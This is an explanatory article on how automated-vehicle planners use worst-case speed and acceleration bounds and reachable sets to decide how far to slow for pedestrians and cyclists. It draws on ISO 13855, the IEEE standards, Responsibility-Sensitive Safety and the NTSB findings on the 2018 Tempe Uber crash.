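# Using worst-case speed bounds to decide how far an automated vehicle should slow for unpredictable road users

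## What a speed bound is and why a planner would use one

An automated vehicle cannot reliably predict how other road users will move next. Its planner, the software that chooses its path and speed, can assume a speed bound, the highest speed another road user could reach. From that bound, the planner calculates everywhere the person could be over the next few seconds, then chooses a speed low enough for the vehicle to stop or get past in every case. The method comes from robotics and control engineering, where researchers try to prove a movement safe before a machine carries it out.

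A car is travelling at 30 km/h along a residential street, and a person is standing near the kerb, 2 m from the strip of road the car is about to drive over. They may be waiting for a lift, reading a phone or about to cross. The car's sensors can measure where the person is and that they are standing still, but not what they will do next. The planner still has to choose a speed.

### Forecasting one movement or bounding them all

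Most methods try to forecast what a road user will do. In *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, Koschi, Pek and colleagues group pedestrian prediction methods by their output. Some predict the most likely path or a likely crossing time from clues such as the person's previous path, head direction and distance from the kerb. Others assign probabilities to several possible paths. A smaller group computes a bounded set that contains every path the person could take.

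The most likely forecast for the person at the kerb is probably that they will stay there. A planner that relies on this forecast keeps the car at 30 km/h and will nearly always be right. But Koschi (2021) points out in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* that a car that has planned only for likely behaviour may no longer be able to avoid a collision once someone does something else. Better forecasting doesn't fully solve this, because people change their minds and may not know themselves what they are about to do.

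With a speed bound, a planner can work out where a person could be without predicting what they will do. If the bound is 2 m/s (a brisk walk, used here as a round figure), the person can be at most 2 m from their starting point after one second and 4 m after two. The disc of that radius around the starting point is their reachable set, which contains all the positions they could occupy at that time without breaking the assumed limits on motion. The planner checks its intended path against the disc as it grows, giving stepping into the road the same weight as standing still, however unlikely it looks.

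*Reachability Analysis and its Application to the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars* (Althoff, 2010) explains why a planner would compute a whole set of possible movements instead of simulating thousands of them. A simulation follows one movement at a time and there are infinitely many, so any number of harmless runs may have missed a harmful one. If the planner instead computes a region that certainly contains every possible movement, and the car's path stays clear of it, then none of those movements can cause a collision. This proof holds even if the region is larger than it needs to be. But when the path touches an oversized region, the planner can't tell whether the danger is real and has to treat it as real.

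Engineers call an assumption conservative when it allows for more motion than will occur, which leads to slower driving. Worst-case sets have a reputation for this. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) acknowledges that methods using such sets guarantee safety by covering all possible manoeuvres, but finds that they tend to be so conservative that they restrict what the vehicle can plan. Forecasts are therefore still useful in systems built on bounds. Koschi suggests using the most likely behaviour to make the ride comfortable while the set determines what is safe.

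Das and Ornik (2026), in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, observe that a planner often needs only the distance someone can move in one direction, such as towards the robot, rather than the whole disc. At the kerb, that direction is straight towards the car's strip of road. Under a plain speed bound, the distance is the bound multiplied by the time, so it depends heavily on the single speed assumed.

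### What the planner may not know

The person at the kerb is the simplest case, because the vehicle has already detected, classified and located them. The planner lacks only their intent, so it uses the speed bound instead.

Sensors sometimes detect an object without identifying what it is. A low shape beside a gate could be a child on foot or a child on a scooter, and the two have different top speeds. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, note that children on bicycles or roller skates can outpace even a running adult. For its guarantee to hold whatever the object turns out to be, a planner must use the highest speed bound among the candidates that the sensors have not ruled out.

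A person may also be somewhere the sensors can't see, such as the gap between two parked vans. There may be nobody there, and the planner has no measured position to grow a disc from, so it has to assume a starting place as well as a speed. Koschi does this by creating phantom objects, imagined road users that the planner treats as real, in every safety-relevant area outside the sensors' view.

### From the person's speed to the car's

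To connect the person's possible movement to the car's speed, the planner needs a little geometry. The lateral gap is the sideways distance between the person and the strip of road the vehicle will sweep, 2 m in the scene above. The collision point is where the person's shortest route meets that strip. The response time runs from the moment the person starts to move, or first comes into view, until the brakes take effect. The car's stopping distance is then

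stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the car's speed in metres per second, t the response time and a the deceleration. The first term is the ground covered before the brakes take effect and the second is the ground covered while braking. With a response time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 6.5 m/s²:

- at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s), 4.17 m + 5.34 m = 9.5 m
- at 50 km/h (13.89 m/s), 6.94 m + 14.84 m = 21.8 m

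The speed goes up by two thirds, but the stopping distance more than doubles because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

The deceleration and the response time are both assumptions. The 6.5 m/s² comes from Graubohm and colleagues, who put it at the lower end of the average deceleration that ordinary passenger cars achieve. They add that a car may achieve less than 1 m/s² in winter. The half-second response time is fairly optimistic. They accept that a perception system may classify and track a new road user within 0.4 s, but they allow a full second because the response time also includes the delay before the brakes respond. With a one-second response time, the car at 30 km/h needs 13.7 m to stop instead of 9.5 m.

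At 2 m/s the person covers the 2 m gap in one second, under the conservative assumption that they are a point that reaches full speed instantly. In that second a car holding 30 km/h travels 8.3 m. If the car is less than 8.3 m from the collision point when the person sets off, it can hold its speed and its front will be past before they arrive. If it is more than 9.5 m away, it can stop. Between 8.3 m and 9.5 m it can do neither, and it will hit a person who steps out.

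At 20 km/h this band disappears. The car travels 5.6 m in the second and needs only 5.2 m to stop, so wherever it is when the person moves, it can either get past or stop in time. Slowing down for a speed bound just means that the planner looks for a speed with no such band.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that the front of the car will not strike anyone, provided that no road user exceeds the assumed limits on motion, the sensors detect every relevant road user to within a known error, and the car responds and brakes at least as well as the planner assumed.

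Althoff and Dolan, in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, are unusually explicit about the conditions on which their safety guarantee depends. They assume that the sensors detect all relevant traffic, that the models cover all relevant real behaviour, and that other road users obey traffic rules until the system detects a violation. They also allow a designer to choose limits that capture behaviour only up to some probability, such as 99.999%, in which case safety is also only probabilistic. The guarantee is a mathematical result about a model of the street, and how well it applies to the real street depends on the numbers used in the model.

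Graubohm and colleagues restrict their calculation to frontal collisions because no choice of speed can prevent a person from running into the side of the car, even when it has already stopped. Side impacts can still injure the person, and how badly depends partly on the car's speed and shape.

*Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments*, by Liu, Roehm and colleagues, requires a stricter standard called passive safety, under which a robot must have stopped completely before any contact can happen, on any side. Koschi doubts that this suits roads, because it lets a vehicle stop anywhere, including in front of traffic that has no room left to avoid it. No standard gives absolute safety, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if the cars around it drive into it.

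The guarantee also doesn't cover perception errors. If the detector misses a person, the planner draws no disc for them. Smaller errors are easier to handle. Koschi and colleagues start from a range of possible positions and velocities wide enough to contain the measurement error, and grow the set from there.

Some people do break the bound. Liu and colleagues checked their model of pedestrian motion against labelled video of a street in Zurich, and 241 of 20,084 test cases fell outside the predicted sets. In 229 of those, the person moved faster than the assumed maximum, and in the other 12 they changed direction too sharply. Although 98.8% is a good pass rate for a model, it is rather poor for a guarantee. Liu and colleagues conclude that their limits suit closed settings such as production plants, where the operator can require people to walk. Koschi and colleagues partly address the problem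 with a system that raises the bound when a person's measured speed is close to exceeding it. But the system can do this only once the person is already moving fast, and by then the car may have used up the distance it needed to slow down.

While its conditions hold, the guarantee must also continue from one moment to the next, because a plan that is safe for two seconds may leave the car with no safe way to continue. In Althoff and Dolan's method, the car accepts a new plan only if it ends in a stop at a safe place and the whole plan, including the stop, has passed the check. If the next plan fails, the car continues with the last one that passed, which is called the fail-safe plan. It brakes to a halt only if it repeatedly fails to find a new plan that passes.

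### Where the idea comes from

Factories have long used an assumed approach speed to decide how far from a machine to place a safety device, such as a light curtain that stops a press when someone breaks the beam. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of ISO 13855, governs that distance. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula as S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z. K is the speed bound, the assumed speed at which a person or a limb approaches, and T is the time until the machine is safe. K × T is therefore how far a person could get in that time. The other terms allow for reaching past the curtain before it triggers and for supplementary distances.

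A factory designer knows how long a machine takes to stop and chooses the separation distance accordingly, but a car on a street has little control over the gap and can mostly adjust only its speed. The 2024 edition of the standard covers a similar case, machines that maintain a separation distance by changing their own speed or path. Its use outside a factory is limited because it leaves out running, jumping and falling, and applies only to the protection of people aged 14 and over. Researchers working on robots and automated cars, including Liu, Koschi, Graubohm and their colleagues, have nevertheless used its walking speeds.

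Reachability analysis, which computes every state a system could get into, was applied to cars separately. *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars using Verification Techniques* (Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, 2007) proposed checking, as a car drives, whether it will avoid obstacles and other traffic, using imprecise measurements of their positions and speeds. Althoff's dissertation three years later computed crash probabilities for road traffic instead of pure worst-case sets, because if every physically possible movement counts, two cars passing each other on a straight road are already in danger. In 2014, Althoff and Dolan returned to worst-case sets and made them workable by assuming that other road users obey traffic rules until they are seen breaking them. They tested the method on a real car at Carnegie Mellon University. Koschi and colleagues extended it to pedestrians in 2018.

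Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, had meanwhile reached a similar compromise by starting from negligence law. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for safe distances and for who is responsible for a collision. They argue that a driver who allowed for the extreme worst case could not drive at all, so human drivers make reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do, and machines should make such assumptions explicit. RSS expresses them as numerical parameters for response time, acceleration and braking. Values that allow for worse behaviour make the safety proof hold in more real situations, but also make the car more cautious. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what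 every driver, human or robotic, may assume about others.

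## Choosing the maximum speed to assume

The speed bound determines how soon the person standing 2 m from the car's path could be in front of it. Published speeds for people on foot range from 1.4 m/s to more than 12 m/s, so this time can differ almost ninefold depending on the designer's choice.

Some of these values come from test procedures and factory safety, and Graubohm and colleagues discuss several of them. Others are measurements. The standards body IEEE (2022) tabulated speeds from earlier studies in slides presenting its standard on assumptions about other road users. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) takes its speeds from nearly three hours of drone recordings over a university campus in Aachen.

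| Speed | What it describes | Time to cover 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s (5 km/h) | pedestrian dummy in official tests | 1.44 s |
| 1.6 m/s | walking speed in ISO 13855 | 1.25 s |
| 2.0 m/s | roughly where adults change from walking to running | 1.00 s |
| 2.8 m/s (10 km/h) | a young child running | 0.71 s |
| 4.6 m/s | fastest jaywalker in a study that IEEE lists | 0.43 s |
| 8.2 m/s | fastest crossing pedestrian in Certad and colleagues' data | 0.24 s |
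| over 10 m/s | a sprinter | under 0.20 s |

The 5 km/h figure is a test setting that lets testers compare cars under the same conditions. It is a poor guide to how fast a pedestrian might move. Graubohm and colleagues point out that even young children can run at twice the test speed, which gives the 2.8 m/s in the table. Older children are faster still, so 2.8 m/s is not an upper limit for all children.

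Graubohm and colleagues use 1.6 m/s in their example. Pilz confirms that the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 keeps this value for walking. The standard's 2.0 m/s value applies to hands and arms reaching towards a machine, not to running. ISO adds that other kinds of approach can be faster or slower than its values.

For people on foot, the justification for 2.0 m/s is instead that adults usually break into a run at about that speed. This fits the laboratory studies in IEEE's table, where one gives a maximum of 1.8 m/s for walking and another gives an average peak of 2.5 m/s for jogging. A bound of 2.0 m/s therefore covers nearly all walking but almost no running.

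IEEE's table also lists 12.4 m/s for a running jaywalker at a junction. This is slightly faster than the 12.28 m/s peak that Andy Fell reports, for the University of California, in Usain Bolt's 9.69-second 100 metres. The table's figure makes more sense as a limit on human ability than as a speed observed at a junction.

### Cyclists, scooters and children of different ages

Cyclists need a much higher bound. The fastest one that Certad and colleagues recorded crossing the road was travelling at 13.1 m/s (47 km/h), on a campus where the limit for cars is 50 km/h, but their data covers only 173 encounters. Traffic rules also do less to narrow down where cyclists might go. *Model-Based Prediction of Two-Wheelers* bounds their positions by physics because two-wheelers obey traffic rules far less than cars do.

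There is less evidence for scooters. IEEE's review found values for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and identified other vulnerable road users as a gap in the literature. A legal limit is a starting point (Germany restricts electric scooters to 20 km/h, or 5.6 m/s), but a rider can exceed it downhill or on a modified scooter.

The table doesn't break down children's speeds by year of age. Setting one bound for six-year-olds and another for twelve-year-olds would require separate speed measurements for each age and sensors that could tell the two apart. Without both, the planner has to use the maximum speed for any age the child could be.

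### A physical limit, a percentile or what is foreseeable

In theory, the safest bound is the fastest speed a human can run. If the planner assumes 12.4 m/s, nobody on foot can break the guarantee by running. But under that assumption, a person at the kerb could be in the car's path in 0.16 s, much less than even the optimistic half-second response time used earlier. The car would therefore have to crawl whenever someone was near the road.

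A designer can instead use a high percentile of measured speeds, such as the speed that 99.9% of pedestrians stay below. This makes the expected failure rate explicit, but the rate holds only for people like those in the sample. People chasing a ball or a bus are rare among all pedestrians but probably much more common among those who enter the road without warning, so a percentile taken over all pedestrians is likely to understate how fast that group moves.

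The bound can change greatly with the choice of sample. Certad and colleagues sorted encounters by situation and took the highest speed in each. Among 4,416 encounters with pedestrians who were alongside the car, the fastest sideways movement was 0.22 m/s. Among 1,464 encounters with pedestrians crossing without a crosswalk, the highest speed was 8.24 m/s, 37 times as fast. The first figure is low largely because they defined that situation as one in which the paths of the person and the car never meet. Someone standing on the pavement fits that definition until they step out, so using 0.22 m/s as their maximum sideways speed would exclude the movement the bound is meant to cover.

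*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) also groups pedestrians, in this case by behaviour mode, and builds the reachable set from recordings of pedestrians in the same mode as the person in front of the car. This can give a much tighter set than a single bound for everyone, but it makes assigning the person to the right mode more important.

IEEE asks for assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour, which it defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A sprint from the kerb is technically possible, but whether its rate is credible depends on the street, and the definition gives no threshold.

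Certad and colleagues meet the definition by using the highest speed they recorded. If encounters are independent and the next pedestrian comes from the same population, the chance that this person exceeds the highest of 1,464 earlier speeds is 1 in 1,465. One driver might not see this happen for years, but a fleet that met 10,000 such crossings a day would see about seven pedestrians exceed that speed daily. Events that frequent are hard to call unforeseeable, even though most would be harmless because the car would be far enough away.

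### What the IEEE standards require

The main industry document on these assumptions is IEEE 2846-2022, *Standard for Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems*. It lists the assumptions that a developer must consider in a set of common driving situations, but the developer chooses the values.

In IEEE's slides, which describe a late draft, the sample list for a pedestrian crossing the car's path contains a maximum forward speed, a maximum rate of turning and a maximum response time. Each appears as an inequality such as v(t) ≤ v_max, with no number for v_max. Certad and colleagues wrote their paper to supply these numbers and knew of no earlier attempt to do so from real data.

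The slides mention two numbers that regulators had set, both about cars. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping counts any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. German rules allow an automated vehicle to assume that the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s². According to IEEE, these were the only such assumptions in regulation at the start of 2022. Regulators had not set a number for how fast a pedestrian might move.

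IEEE's *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022), a white paper published as a companion to the standard, reviews 30 documents and is the source of the pedestrian speeds in the slides. Developers can use it as evidence for the value they choose, but it doesn't require them to adopt a particular one. They also can't copy a value from it without checking what was measured, because its entries mix averages with maximums, and laboratory jogging with behaviour at junctions.

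IEEE's more recent *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2025), or IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to choose values for these assumptions in a given situation, update them as it develops, and validate them by examining how the safety model behaves when using them. Its abstract describes methods but mentions no fixed values.

The amendment to the base standard, IEEE 2846a-2025, adds driving situations and road users. IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) lists the approved draft as on sale, with a formal reissue due that summer. The amendment's published scope again includes a minimum set of assumptions and doesn't mention numerical limits. On this evidence, two developers could follow the standards while assuming maximum speeds of 2 m/s and 8 m/s on the same street.

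The IEEE working group's page, *WG*, places perception and prediction errors outside the scope of the base standard and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A developer who follows the standard therefore still has to work out how large the sensor errors might be.

### Limiting acceleration as well as speed

A bound on speed alone assumes that a standing person can reach top speed instantly, which exaggerates the danger only a little if that speed is 2 m/s but a great deal if it is 10 m/s. In the race that Fell describes, Bolt reached his top speed 7.17 s after leaving the blocks.

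A bound on acceleration removes most of the exaggeration. If a person starts from rest and accelerates at a steady rate a up to a top speed v, the time they need to cover a distance d is

t = d/v + v/(2a), if they reach top speed before covering d

t = √(2d/a), if they don't

For the 2 m gap at the kerb, the times in seconds are:

| Speed bound | No limit on acceleration | 0.6 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 3.09 m/s² | 6.45 m/s² |
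|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 1.00 | 2.58 | 1.50 | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| 2.8 m/s | 0.71 | 2.58 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.93 |
| 10 m/s | 0.20 | 2.58 | 1.41 | 1.14 | 0.79 |

The lowest acceleration, 0.6 m/s², is close to the strongest sideways acceleration Certad and colleagues found among pedestrians alongside the car (0.59 m/s²). It has the same weakness as their 0.22 m/s, because it describes people who did not step out. The 2 m/s² is a round figure for a brisk start. The 3.09 m/s² is an estimate for Usain Bolt, and 6.45 m/s² is the highest value Certad and colleagues recorded for a crossing pedestrian.

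The acceleration figure for someone on a campus in Aachen is twice Bolt's, partly because such figures depend on the period they cover. A sprinter accelerates hardest in the first few strides and less and less after that. Averaged over the whole 7.17 s, Bolt's acceleration is only 1.7 m/s², so the 3.09 m/s² is presumably an average over a shorter stretch. A planner that used 3.09 m/s² as a maximum would underestimate how hard a strong runner can accelerate in the first half-second, the period that matters most for someone close to the road.

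Measurement error may explain the rest. The drone camera took 25 frames a second. If each position is wrong by up to 1 cm, an acceleration computed from three successive frames can be wrong by up to 25 m/s². Smoothing removes most of this error, but what remains is most likely to affect the highest value, which the designer wants to use.

For a person standing near the road, the acceleration bound can matter far more than the speed bound. At 3.09 m/s², raising the speed bound from 2.8 m/s to 10 m/s shortens the time to cover 2 m by only 0.03 s, because nobody gets close to 10 m/s in that distance. A designer can therefore allow for sprinters with little effect on the time. The designer still has to choose an acceleration bound, and raising it from 0.6 to 6.45 m/s² under the same 10 m/s speed bound cuts the time from 2.58 s to 0.79 s.

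An acceleration bound is much less useful when the person is already moving. A child running towards the road at 2.8 m/s will cover the gap in 0.71 s without accelerating.

### The Tempe crash and objects that sensors cannot identify

Using any of these values requires knowing what kind of road user the car is facing. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group failed to classify correctly a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, struck and killed her.

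The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what the software had made of her from the vehicle's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not on the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the SUV's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between static and along the next lane |
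| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane next to the SUV's |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The software first gave each object a goal based on its class. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It then adjusted the prediction using the object's previous positions. It gave no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as static.

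Every time the classification changed, the software also discarded the object's previous positions. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the software had only her latest position and usually predicted that she would stay there. When a classification lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the road, because that is how vehicles and bicycles travel. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even a pedestrian classification might not have been enough, because the software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict their crossing only from their measured velocity, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

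In effect, the system assigned a speed bound of zero to the objects it was least able to interpret. A planner using worst-case bounds would have assigned them the highest bound still possible.

The NTSB's measurements allow a rough calculation of what that would have meant. At the first detection, the woman was about 3 m from the central reservation and the SUV was about 107 m away, travelling at 71 km/h. The lane widths put the near edge of the SUV's lane about 7 m ahead of her. To cover that distance in the 5.6 s before impact, she would have needed to move at 1.3 m/s. Every speed in the first table of this section is higher than that, and so is any sensible bound for a bicycle. The planner would not have needed to classify her as a pedestrian or a bicycle, because either could have reached the SUV's lane before it passed.

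A planner that used a bound would also have had room to act. The system limited its braking to 7 m/s² and applied it gradually. With a one-second response time added, the SUV needed about 61 m to stop from 71 km/h. To stop in time, the planner would have had to start responding no later than a little over three seconds before the impact. The actual system recognised an emergency only 1.2 s before impact. It then held back its braking for a second, a delay Uber had designed to avoid reacting to false alarms. The human operator, who was supposed to step in, had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show.

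A planner that allows for a running person or a cyclist whenever it cannot identify an object will slow down unnecessarily for bins and road signs. Uber's maps already recorded fixed features such as buildings and signs, so a planner could have excluded them. For anything near the road that was not on the map, it would have had to slow down until the sensors could rule out the faster classes.

The woman's movement would also have met IEEE's later definition of reasonably foreseeable behaviour. Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they occasionally encountered people crossing away from junctions. Uber trained its operators for such crossings, but its software made no allowance for them.

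Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. It also removed the one-second delay before braking. When Uber ran the crash data through the new version, the software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 s before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 s before it. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself. It had also changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the earlier positions.

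### Setting a bound and checking it in use

A developer can start by listing the types of road user that the sensors can reliably tell apart and the places where the vehicle will drive. A site where the operator can require everyone to walk may justify a pedestrian bound of 1.6 m/s. On a residential street, the pedestrian bound has to cover at least a running child, and 2.8 m/s is the low end of the range for running children. A street with a cycle route needs a bound for cyclists that is several times higher. Each type also needs an acceleration bound, which should be based on the first moments of movement rather than averaged over a whole run.

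The developer should add measurement error to the person's measured position and speed, not to the speed bound. If the position could be wrong by 0.2 m, a 2 m gap should be treated as 1.8 m, which a person moving at 2 m/s could cross in 0.9 s instead of 1 s. Raising the bound could produce the same margin, but it would make it harder to tell whether a later violation came from a fast pedestrian or a bad measurement.

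The developer then needs to test the bound on recordings that played no part in setting it. Even if nobody breaks the bound in n independent encounters, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. With 1,464 encounters, that is 1 in 488. To support a claim of 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 encounters without a violation, on streets like those where the vehicle will drive. A separate count of people who move towards the road is also useful, because a combined count could hide their violations among the many people who stroll along the pavement.

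The developer has to keep counting violations once the vehicles are in service. Planning software such as CommonRoad's *SPOT* drops an assumption about an individual as soon as that person violates it, but the developer also needs fleet totals, sorted by place and type of road user. Most violations happen too far from the car to cause harm, so the developer can use them to find a bad assumption long before it leads to a collision. If a fleet encounters 10,000 crossings a day and the developer has assumed a violation rate of 1 in 100,000, the logs should show about one violation every ten days. Several a day outside the same school would mean the bound for that street is too low.

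## Computing where the person could be

Once a developer has chosen a top speed and an acceleration limit, the planner must compute the region of the street where the person could be, and recompute it with each new set of sensor measurements. Koschi and colleagues published a method for pedestrians in 2018 that is simple enough to follow by hand. It is a good introduction to later methods, which mostly change the limits, the shape of the region or the way the planner obtains them.

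### One set for each limit

The method treats the person as a point that can accelerate in any direction at any moment, with acceleration up to a_max and speed up to v_max. The default a_max is 0.6 m/s², taken from labelled street video, and the default v_max is 2.0 m/s.

The exact region is awkward to compute when both limits apply at once, so the method computes one set for each limit and keeps the overlap. Anyone who obeys both limits must be in the overlap, although it may also include a few places they couldn't quite reach.

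Take the acceleration limit first. A person at position p₀ with velocity v₀ who simply carries on will be at p₀ + v₀·t after t seconds. Accelerating as hard as the limit allows can move them at most ½·a_max·t² away from that point, in any direction:

acceleration set at time t = disc with centre p₀ + v₀·t and radius ½·a_max·t²

The radius grows with the square of time, so after a while the disc implies impossible speeds. The speed limit starts to matter at the earliest moment the person could reach top speed, which is

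T = (v_max − current speed) / a_max

From then on, the method assumes that the person could be moving at top speed in any direction:

speed set at time t = acceleration set at time T, extended by v_max·(t − T) on every side

Until T the planner uses the acceleration set alone, and after T it uses the overlap of the two.

For a person standing still, T is 2.0/0.6 = 3.3 s, so only the acceleration limit matters during the first 3.3 seconds. Later work by the same group raised it. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, used 1.0 m/s² by default and 2.0 m/s² for a test in a car park. With a speed bound of 2 m/s throughout, a standing person can move this far:

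| Acceleration limit | After 1 s | After 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s² | 0.3 m | 1.2 m |
| 1.0 m/s² | 0.5 m | 2.0 m |
| 2.0 m/s² | 1.0 m | 3.0 m |
| none | 2.0 m | 4.0 m |

After one second, the 2018 limits give a disc with 1/44 of the area that the speed bound alone would give. This reduction is only as reliable as the acceleration limit of 0.6 m/s². Someone who accelerates briskly from a standstill at 2 m/s² will have covered 1 m by then, rather than the 0.3 m that the limit allows.

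The limit also restricts how quickly a walker can stop. The model predicts that a person walking at 1.4 m/s will be between 1.6 m and 3.7 m further along after two seconds. Most people can stop from a walk within a step or so, but under the model's limit of 0.6 m/s² they need 2.3 s and 1.6 m. A car's plan to pass close behind this person would therefore be safe only if they did not stop abruptly.

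Some researchers add a third limit, on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) mentions a pedestrian model of this kind. With a jerk limit, the distance a person can cover from a standing start initially grows with the cube of time, so the limit shrinks the set most in the first fraction of a second. The developer must also justify the value chosen for this limit.

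Koschi and colleagues compute the set for short slices of time rather than separate instants, because the car might hit the person between two instants. They take the positions the person would coast to by the start and end of the slice, join them into one shape, and extend it by the radius for the end of the slice. Longer slices give larger sets but need less computing. Predicting one pedestrian took 23 ms with 0.1 s slices and 5 ms with 0.5 s slices, in MATLAB on an ordinary processor. Koschi and Althoff's later C++ version, running in a test car, took about 10 ms on average to predict two seconds ahead for everyone around the car.

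### Body size and measurement error

Koschi and colleagues represent each person as a circle with a radius of 0.35 m to account for body width. To allow for measurement error, they start from a disc of possible positions and ranges of possible speeds and headings.

An error in position adds the same distance at every moment, whereas an error in speed adds more as time passes. Until T, a standing person's furthest reach in the direction they are facing is

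reach = body radius + position error + speed error × t + ½·a_max·t²

In the recordings that Koschi and colleagues used for their first test, made from a moving vehicle, the position error ranged from 0.19 m to 0.96 m and the speed error from 0.21 m/s to 1.5 m/s. With the 2018 limits, those errors have the following effect on the person at the kerb, whose centre is 2 m from the car's strip of road:

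| What the calculation includes | Reach after 1 s | Reach after 2 s | Time to reach the strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| point, no error | 0.30 m | 1.20 m | 2.58 s |
| body | 0.65 m | 1.55 m | 2.35 s |
| body and smallest errors | 1.05 m | 2.16 m | 1.88 s |
| body and largest errors | 3.10 m | 5.10 m | 0.42 s |

The largest position and speed errors may not have occurred together, so the last row is an extreme case. In that row, the planner must assume that a person standing still might already be walking at 1.5 m/s. The person could then reach the strip in less than half the time that a 2 m/s speed bound gives for a perfectly measured point. With a poor tracker, the choice of acceleration limit makes almost no difference.

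Shrinking the starting set is therefore worthwhile. In *Situational awareness using set-based estimation and vehicular communication*, Narri, Alanwar and colleagues (2025) move the previous set forward by the person's possible motion and keep only the part consistent with the new measurement. They do this separately for sensors on the car, on another vehicle and at the roadside, then intersect the results. The final set is smaller than any one sensor could provide, and it is guaranteed to contain the person as long as every measurement is within its stated error. They tried the method with Scania vehicles on a test track. They assume no sensor reports a false detection. If the sets don't overlap at all, something has gone wrong, and they leave that case to future work.

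### Using traffic rules to shrink the set

For anyone near the kerb, the set of positions they could reach soon extends into the road. To keep the car moving, Koschi wants the planner to account only for "acceptable" behaviour, which is anything physically possible that traffic rules permit. In his example, pedestrians may walk across the road but not run.

The 2018 method takes its rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty. It begins by assuming that the person will stay on the pavement or on crossings where they have priority, and removes the rest of the road from the set. It then restores parts of the road as the person's movement contradicts each assumption:

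| Assumption | When the planner drops it | What the planner adds to the set |
|---|---|---|
| They use a crossing only when they have priority | They are on a crossing without priority | All crossings |
| They stay off the road elsewhere | They can no longer stop before the kerb | A disc large enough for them to stop in |
| If they step into the road, they stop | They can't stop within that disc, or are already too far into the road | A corridor 2 m wide, straight across the road |
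| They don't walk along the road | Their possible starting position overlaps the road | A strip 1 m wide along the edge |

A person standing on the pavement can always stay there. So as long as their possible starting position is clear of the road, the planner removes all road outside the crossings from the set of places they could be, and the car doesn't have to slow down for them. This means the rules exclude stepping into the road away from a crossing, which is the movement the speed bound was supposed to cover.

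How soon the planner puts the road back into the area where a person could be depends on how fast they move. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s needs 1.6 m to stop under the assumed limits, so the planner allows for them stepping into the road once they are that close to the kerb. If someone standing with half a metre between their body and the kerb accelerates towards it at 2 m/s², a planner with perfect measurements restores part of the road 0.34 s later. A car at 30 km/h travels 2.8 m in that time, and any delay in tracking the person adds to this distance.

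Measurement error can delay the change further. The planner assumes a person will stay off the road until the measurements, allowing for error, rule out that the person could stop in time. If the measured speed of 1.4 m/s could be wrong by 1.5 m/s, the person might be standing still, so the planner keeps the assumption. Measurement error therefore enlarges the set of physically possible positions but also makes the planner assume for longer that the person will follow the traffic rules.

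Koschi and colleagues show the sequence with a recorded pedestrian who has just stepped into the road at 1.40 m/s. At first, the planner allows for the person entering the road and stopping, but not for them crossing it. Half a second later, after another step, the person is moving at 1.58 m/s and the planner adds the corridor to the far side. A car at 50 km/h has travelled about 7 m by then, and its earlier plan may not be safe against the larger set of possible positions.

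With the rules switched on, the method guarantees what Koschi calls legal safety, meaning that the car won't collide with anyone who obeys the rules. But developers can switch off individual rules in advance. Koschi and colleagues suggest that software for predicting intentions could switch rules off for a child playing beside the road, and widen the strip and the corridor at the same time.

The planner never drops the limits on speed and acceleration. It raises them when it measures a higher value:

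new speed bound = the larger of v_max and (measured speed + speed error + 0.1 m/s)

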